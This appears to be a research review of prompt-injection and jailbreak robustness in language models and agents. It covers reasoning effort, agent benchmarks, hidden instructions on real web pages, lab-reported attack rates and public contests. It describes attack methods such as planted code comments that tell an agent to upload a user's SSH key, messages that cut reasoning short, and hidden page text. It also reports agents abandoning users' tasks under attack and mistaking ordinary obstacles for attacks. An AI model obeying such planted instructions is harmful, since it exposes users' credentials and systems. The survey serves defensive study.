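McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust. They compared three image-reading models that had received little, moderate and extensive adversarial training. In one test, they told each model not to let text in a picture influence its description, then searched for changes to the picture that would produce a chosen response. They measured the attacker's loss, which is lower when the attack is closer to succeeding.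 After 100 steps of this search, the instruction raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust model, but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 for the least robust one.

McDonald and colleagues found that a model built on gpt-oss 20B gained little from longer reasoning until they retrained the part that processes images. If an attack corrupts what the model perceives, longer reasoning starts from the wrong information.

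### Attacks that shorten or waste the reasoning

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make it reason less. OpenAI's researchers found a message that did this and combined it with 64 examples of the attacker's goal. The combination worked better than the examples alone, particularly on o1-mini. The attack is easier to detect if developers watch for unusually short reasoning. Most of the study's other attacks left the amount of reasoning unchanged or increased it.

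At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on cases with a typical amount. The researchers suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and they call a deliberate attempt to cause this "nerd sniping". Some prompts may instead be confusing enough to cause both long reasoning and failure. Either way, the result is compatible with the overall benefit of higher effort, because it compares different cases at the same effort level.

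*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tested a jailbreak that gives the model a lot of harmless material to reason about before the harmful request. Fortune (2025) reported that the attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The study suggests that a long chain of reasoning dilutes the model's attention to its instructions. Because the attack adds the material that lengthens the reasoning, these figures don't show that a higher effort setting would make ordinary jailbreaks more successful.

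*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) notes that longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate when the prompt contains distractions. CatAttack, which adds irrelevant sentences, and *Fragile Thoughts*, which corrupts the reasoning steps, exploit related weaknesses.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of OpenAI's work, using 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning length at between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They cut a model off and asked for its answer when it reached the set length, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

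The results broadly matched OpenAI's. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, followed fell from about 65% to 25%. The success rate of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt fell from about 40% to 20%. The refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed, staying near 70% for Qwen3 8B.

The prompts in the injection test told the models not to follow other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models having more time to apply this rule. Some of the improvement may also come from the very low starting point, because a reasoning model cut off after 100 tokens is working in a way its training didn't prepare it for.

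The trend reversed when the researchers scored the reasoning instead of the final answer. They counted a case as a failure if the reasoning contained unsafe content, the secret or the planted instruction's content. On the injection test, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of cases without a failure fell from about 90% to below 20%.

They explain this with the same mathematics as repeated attempts, treating each token as an attempt. If every token has at least a 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Lengthening a given piece of reasoning can't lower that chance, so part of the reversal follows from how the measure is defined. The measure matters most when the attacker can read the reasoning and wants to get a secret or dangerous information from it. It matters less in an ordinary prompt injection,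 where the attacker wants to change the final answer and the model may mention a planted instruction only to reject it.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it reasons, because a harmful action takes effect even if the final answer is safe. When Wu and colleagues let models write simulated tool calls in their reasoning, the share of attacks that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The calls did nothing, and the models had no built-in ability to call tools, so a real agent might behave differently.

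### Reasoning models compared with similar models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with similar models that don't reason before answering. They used 35 sets of attack prompts and sampled three responses to each prompt. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others, but the results varied greatly by attack.

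| Attack | Sets of prompts | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP jailbreaks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The small overall advantage depends on how many sets of prompts each attack had. If all seven attacks had equal weight, the averages would be 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others.

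The largest reversals also differed between model families. TAP's success rate was 3.7% against DeepSeek V3 and 81.5% against DeepSeek R1. It also rose between the Qwen models, from 40.7% to 81.5%, but fell between the Llama models, from 48.1% to 25.9%. These percentages fit a sample of 27 responses per model, which could be nine prompts sampled three times. The rise for DeepSeek is too large to be sampling noise, but it may not hold for other TAP prompts.

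The models in each pair also differ in ways other than reasoning. The Llama pair consists of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia. In the Qwen pair, the non-reasoning model is a coding specialist, which could explain why it wrote malware more often (88.6% versus 61.7%). Krishna and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of reasoning and different training, whereas OpenAI changed only the amount of reasoning.

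### Evidence from 2026

Newer tests on single models have found that reasoning can reduce the success of prompt injection, increase it or make little difference. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares three Claude models with extended thinking off and on. The table gives success rates for a single attempt, without the additional filters Anthropic uses in its products. The first figure in each cell is with thinking off.

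| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% / 18.3% | 19.0% / 41.8% | 16.2% / 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% / 0.3% | 35.4% / 28.0% | 5.1% / 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 20.0% / 17.8% | 0.5% / 0.3% |

Extended thinking reduced attack success in coding for both models on which any attack succeeded, but it more than doubled the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 in computer use. The computer-use results after 200 attempts are all consistent with a test of only 14 attack goals, so a few goals could account for much of the difference.

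On a separate tool-use benchmark with 19 scenarios, thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7% after 100 attempts. Anthropic says that thinking had, by contrast, made earlier Claude models more robust. That may be true of this benchmark, but in the browser tests thinking made both earlier models slightly more vulnerable.

Reasoning effort made little difference for GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 560 agent tasks with planted instructions written by an attacking model. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. At medium effort, the same attacking model succeeded on 69.6% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in the family, so the choice of model mattered far more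 than reasoning effort. The attacking model had trained against both Luna and Terra.

Reasoning made planted instructions more effective in *RedPhys* (2026), which tests models that interpret physical scenes. These instructions succeeded against Qwen3.5 9B 54.6% of the time with reasoning off, 66.8% at medium effort and 66.5% at high effort. A 12-point gap over 400 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. The similar results at medium and high effort are less informative because the average output was about 2,000 tokens at both settings. Reasoning hardly changed the effectiveness of attacks that altered the images.

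*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) also found that thinking made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly all settings. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated planted tasks but no better at recognising them. That would raise $a$ while leaving $w$ unchanged, as in OpenAI's results at very low effort.

Small tests can easily mislead about whether reasoning raises or lowers attack success rates. In the pilot phase of *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), attacks on a 105-billion-parameter Indian model succeeded in 5 of 12 cases with thinking off and 1 of 11 with it on. In the follow-up, they succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with thinking off and 3 of 12 with it on.

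A difference in the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's arithmetic prompts and Wu et al.'s injection prompts included an instruction to ignore the planted text, so the model had a clear rule to apply when reasoning. An agent that reads a plausible request in an email or file may have no such rule, and its reasoning could lead it to treat the request as part of the user's task.

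*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in outcomes was already settled when an agent read a planted instruction, before it began to reason. Turning thinking on reduced this share by 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46). Thinking had the largest effect when the planted text was written to look like it came from the user, so that the agent seemed to have two legitimate requests. Noticing the instruction early in the reasoning didn't reliably protect the agent. In most of the runs where the agent obeyed the instruction, it had also discussed it early.

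If the outcome depends more on the reasoning the model happens to produce, repeated attempts help an attacker more, even if the single-attempt success rate stays the same.

Attackers can also target the reasoning directly. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded far more often against one of the two models tested than the other, while the same instructions written like a user's message failed every time.

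## Attacks on agents and through live web pages

An attack on an agent usually counts as a success only if the agent does something for the attacker, such as running a command or sending a file, which is harder than getting a model to print a word.

Suppose that a user asks an agent to repair a script, and someone has added a comment to the script telling the agent to upload the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The agent has to open the script, treat the comment as an instruction, find the key and send it. If $r$ is the chance that the agent reads the planted text, $w$ is again the share of planted instructions it follows, and each of $k$ steps works with probability $s$, then

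$$\mathrm{ASR} = r \times w \times s^{k}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, $w = 0.5$ and four steps that each work 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time. An agent that never opens the script, or can't find the key, gets the same credit as one that recognises the attack. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the agent repaired the user's script.

### INFUSE

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested 19 models on 40 tasks that included debugging, organising files, deploying software and fixing security problems. The agent worked inside an isolated computer environment and could issue one command per turn. The benchmark has 56 attacks in five categories:

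- **Data theft (11 attacks):** for example, leaking passwords or SSH keys.
- **Data manipulation (13):** corrupting a project's files or rewriting its history.
- **Privilege escalation (12):** for example, creating an administrator account.
- **System corruption (10):** disabling safeguards or inserting a backdoor.
- **Supply chain attacks (10):** adding unverified programs or tampering with the sources of software packages.

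The researchers planted these instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output. Each attack ran only on tasks with a suitable place for it, and the agent faced each combination once. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without a defence.

Two judges scored each run. GPT-4o-mini read the record of the run and counted the attack as a success if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. An automatic check looked for traces such as a changed protected file or a request to the attacker's server. Averaged over the 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the automatic check. The table gives percentages for 14 of the models, with task completion as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

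| Model | Attack success, model judge | Attack success, automatic check | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 29.9 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.0 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 18.7 | 11.8 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 13.8 | 9.8 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 20.9 | 14.6 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 25.7 | 18.4 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
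| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9 | 36.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 |

Among the three GPT-5 models, vulnerability did not follow capability or release date. GPT-5-Nano, the least capable, had the lowest attack success rate, and GPT-5 had twice the rate of the newer GPT-5.4. The gap between those two is much smaller when measured by the automatic check, which gives 25.8% for GPT-5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

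For most models, the automatic check found fewer successful attacks than the model judge did, which would be expected if agents sometimes start an attacker's task but fail to finish it. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of users' tasks even when not under attack, and its attack success rate was 29.9% according to the judge but 16.2% according to the automatic check. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the automatic check found more successes than the judge. The judge may have missed some, since it tended to under-detect them in a comparison with human labels. The automatic check may also have flagged some innocent commands, because it relies partly on patterns in the commands.

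The researchers note that Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% attack success rate is not evidence of resistance. Its runs repeatedly hit a spending limit, and a run that stops early can't complete the attacker's task.

Results also varied by task. Attack success reached 51.6% on a technical writing task, 49.9% on file organisation and 47.9% on setting up software dependencies. Two security tasks had rates of 49.1% and 36.5%, so a subject that might have prompted caution gave little protection. These task rates appear to cover only 20 of the attacks and 14 of the models, and they aren't comparable with the 19.6% average because those 20 attacks were unusually effective. They had a success rate of 46.5% against GPT-4o-mini, for example, compared with 33.8% for all the attacks. The difference was larger for Gemini 3 Flash (53.0% compared with 20.2%), although the lower figure comes from just 94 runs.

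Nguyen and colleagues looked for properties that might predict a model's vulnerability. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were only weakly related to vulnerability (a correlation of -0.28). Models that took more steps on the unattacked tasks tended to be more vulnerable, but the correlation of about 0.50 falls just short of statistical significance with about 15 models. For any given model, the length of a run was unrelated to attack success, which is evidence against explaining the correlation by longer runs giving an agent more chances to read planted text.

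An attack's success also depends on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The main results come from a simple harness with a single command line. The researchers took attacks that had succeeded there and replayed them in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the model, task and attack unchanged. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again.

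This probably overstates how much safer the commercial harnesses are. Every replayed attack had succeeded once in the original harness, perhaps by luck, and some would have failed there on a second try. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 20.5% of its users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, so it was unlikely to complete an attacker's tasks there either.

### Resistance and usefulness

In INFUSE, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and carried out at least part of the attack in 26.3%, so it did both in at least 20.6% of runs. When an attack succeeded, even in part, the user still got the work they had asked for at least 78% of the time and might have noticed nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate requirements of the task.

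By contrast, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but its completion rate for users' tasks fell by 22.4 points. In at least 39% of its attacked runs, the attack failed but the model still didn't complete the user's task.

The exact size of Haiku's loss is uncertain because its completion rate without an attack comes from 40 runs, one for each task, and could easily be off by several points. When test scripts scored the tasks instead of the model judge, the loss was 9.2 points. Haiku explicitly refused in 0.1% of runs, so refusals explain almost none of the loss. Some attacks replaced part of a file instead of adding to it, which could make a task harder even for an agent that ignored the planted instruction. But GPT-5 faced the same kinds of attack, and its completion rate did not fall.

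A defence can make an agent safer without making it less useful, because a successful attack can itself disrupt the user's task. Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on five models, using a subset of tasks and attacks chosen because its attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions not to obey planted text | 14.3% |
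| Labels marking where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a separate safety filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety filter | 44.0% |

The explicit instructions worked best. They raised task completion by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Paraphrasing slightly increased attack success for two of the five models. The two filters were built to screen chat messages for harmful content, and a request to edit a configuration file doesn't look harmful in that sense.

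Training a model to be suspicious can also cause false alarms. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese-language news report by 鲍, says that OpenAI's October models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle in a safety test for a prompt injection. If an agent dismisses a genuine access warning as an attack, its resistance to injection could make it less safe.

### Injections found on real web pages

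Researchers wrote the attacks in INFUSE. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead collected instructions that people had already placed on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The search could find only known phrasings, so the true number is higher. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

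Many of these instructions would do a user little harm. The most common one tells a model to return random numbers. About 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor is a bot, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. 54 templates account for 95% of all instances. Around 87% are invisible to human visitors, because they are in parts of a page that browsers don't display or are hidden with tricks such as tiny text.

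To find out whether models obey these instructions, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 distinct ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text without code, the page's HTML, a snapshot of the page as a browser would render it, and the server's raw response, which includes the headers sent with the page. The researchers inspected the resulting 5,200 runs by hand. The last column of the table gives the success rate excluding runs that ended in an error.

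| Page format | Planted instruction followed | Runs with an error | Followed, excluding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model to process. A model that fails to read a page can't follow an instruction on it, and the run then counts as a failed attack. Suppose that two models both follow planted text on 10% of the pages they can read, but one reads every page and the other only half of them. Their reported success rates will be 10% and 5%, even though the second model is no more resistant than the first. Checking whether each model also produced a usable summary would expose the difference in how many pages they could read.

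In this study, though, errors explain only part of the gap between formats. Even if the models had obeyed the planted text in 8% of the failed HTML runs, the rate for small models on plain text, the overall rate for HTML would have been 2.7%. The researchers' other explanation therefore seems to account for at least some of the gap. HTML shows that an instruction is inside a hidden element or a comment, while conversion to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

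The plain-text rate may be too low. More than half of the instances found were in the headers, which only the raw response includes. If the sample contained many of those, some plain-text runs had no planted instruction to follow.

Across all formats, small models followed the injected instructions 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for both medium-sized and closed models. Closed models flagged the injection in 25.1% of runs, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it, in some cases by switching to German.

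These rates describe how often instructions already on the web divert a summary. Nobody had tuned the instructions to the models tested, and the models had no tools, so the study doesn't show how often a determined attacker could make a browsing agent take a harmful action.

### Rates published by the laboratories

AI companies now publish prompt injection results for their own models, but the figures vary so much with the test that they can't be used to rank companies. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, attacks never succeeded, even after 200 attempts without additional safeguards. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

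OpenAI's main internal test uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested both models on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected from its public contests. The table shows these results beside Anthropic's.

| Model and test | Attack success | Attempts | Additional safeguards |
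|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 200 | off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 1 | off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 78.6% | 200 | off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 57.1% | 200 | on |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 0.41% | 200 per scenario | not specified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red | 3.77% | averaged per query | not specified |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red | 0.21% | averaged per query | not specified |
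| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 27.0% | 15 per scenario | not specified |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 8.5% | 15 per scenario | on |

The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from a summary of Anthropic's system card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), which gives 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test. The Fable 5 figure is probably a rate per attempt, since a share of scenarios that small would require nearly 250 scenarios. If so, the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked could be far higher. It would be about 56% if the attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

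Even for one model, failure rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, on about 0.05% of its direct ones, which come from the user. OpenAI also tested what Sol would do if, during a browsing task, it found message board posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the posts 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would follow such posts in ordinary use.

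Similar caution applies to Astra's 0.21%, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test the model. Adversarial training usually protects a model best against the kind of attack used in training, as Howe and colleagues found with much smaller classifiers. The Gray Swan result is evidence of improvement from a more independent test. But OpenAI describes only the Astra version in that test as having its safeguards enabled, so they may account for some of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5%.

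In OpenAI's tests, smaller models weren't consistently more or less vulnerable than larger ones in the same family. On GPT-Red's indirect attacks, TechRepublic gives success rates of 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, both slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The order reversed in the next generation. 鲍 reports defence rates that correspond to attack success rates of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying ChatGPT users, and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna, the free version. Luna's rate seems to have risen between generations, although OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

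Both companies have since released newer models, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which these figures don't cover. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. If its claim is right, Carbon is vulnerable even though the attacks in other benchmarks failed.

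### Public competitions and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers test many models in the same way, but it becomes less informative over time. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. A model may pass such a test because its training included the same attacks or similar ones.

When an attack on a live agent fails, the attacker can read the agent's reply, work out why it rejected the planted text, and rewrite that text to suit the user's task. A public contest also draws many people with different ideas and rewards them for finding methods the organisers hadn't thought of.

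In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks succeeded in fewer than one in ten chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants found successful attacks on all 13 models, some of which had defences in place. Nguyen and colleagues report more than 8,000 successes over 41 scenarios. When many people can keep trying, they can find a successful attack on every model even if the success rate per chat is low.

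The success rate per chat in a contest depends on the participants as well as the model. Beginners lower the rate, and people who repeatedly exploit a weakness they have found raise it. Participants may also spend more time on the models or scenarios that seem easiest to beat. The number of different scenarios in which anyone succeeded depends less on these choices, but it tends to grow with the number of participants and the length of the contest.

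Attacks from a contest become a fixed set once researchers replay them on other models. The 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra comes from attacks collected by April 2026, months before the model's release in September, so their writers couldn't adapt them to it. The replays of *LLMail-Inject* emails on GPT-5 have the same limitation. Such results are transfer rates, and an attacker who could study the new model's replies would probably do better.

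Automated attackers can now adapt as well, and at least one has outperformed people. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the test environment from the 13-model contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The gap partly depends on how many attempts each side made and how much time the people had. Even so, a scenario can't be assumed safe just because every human participant failed.
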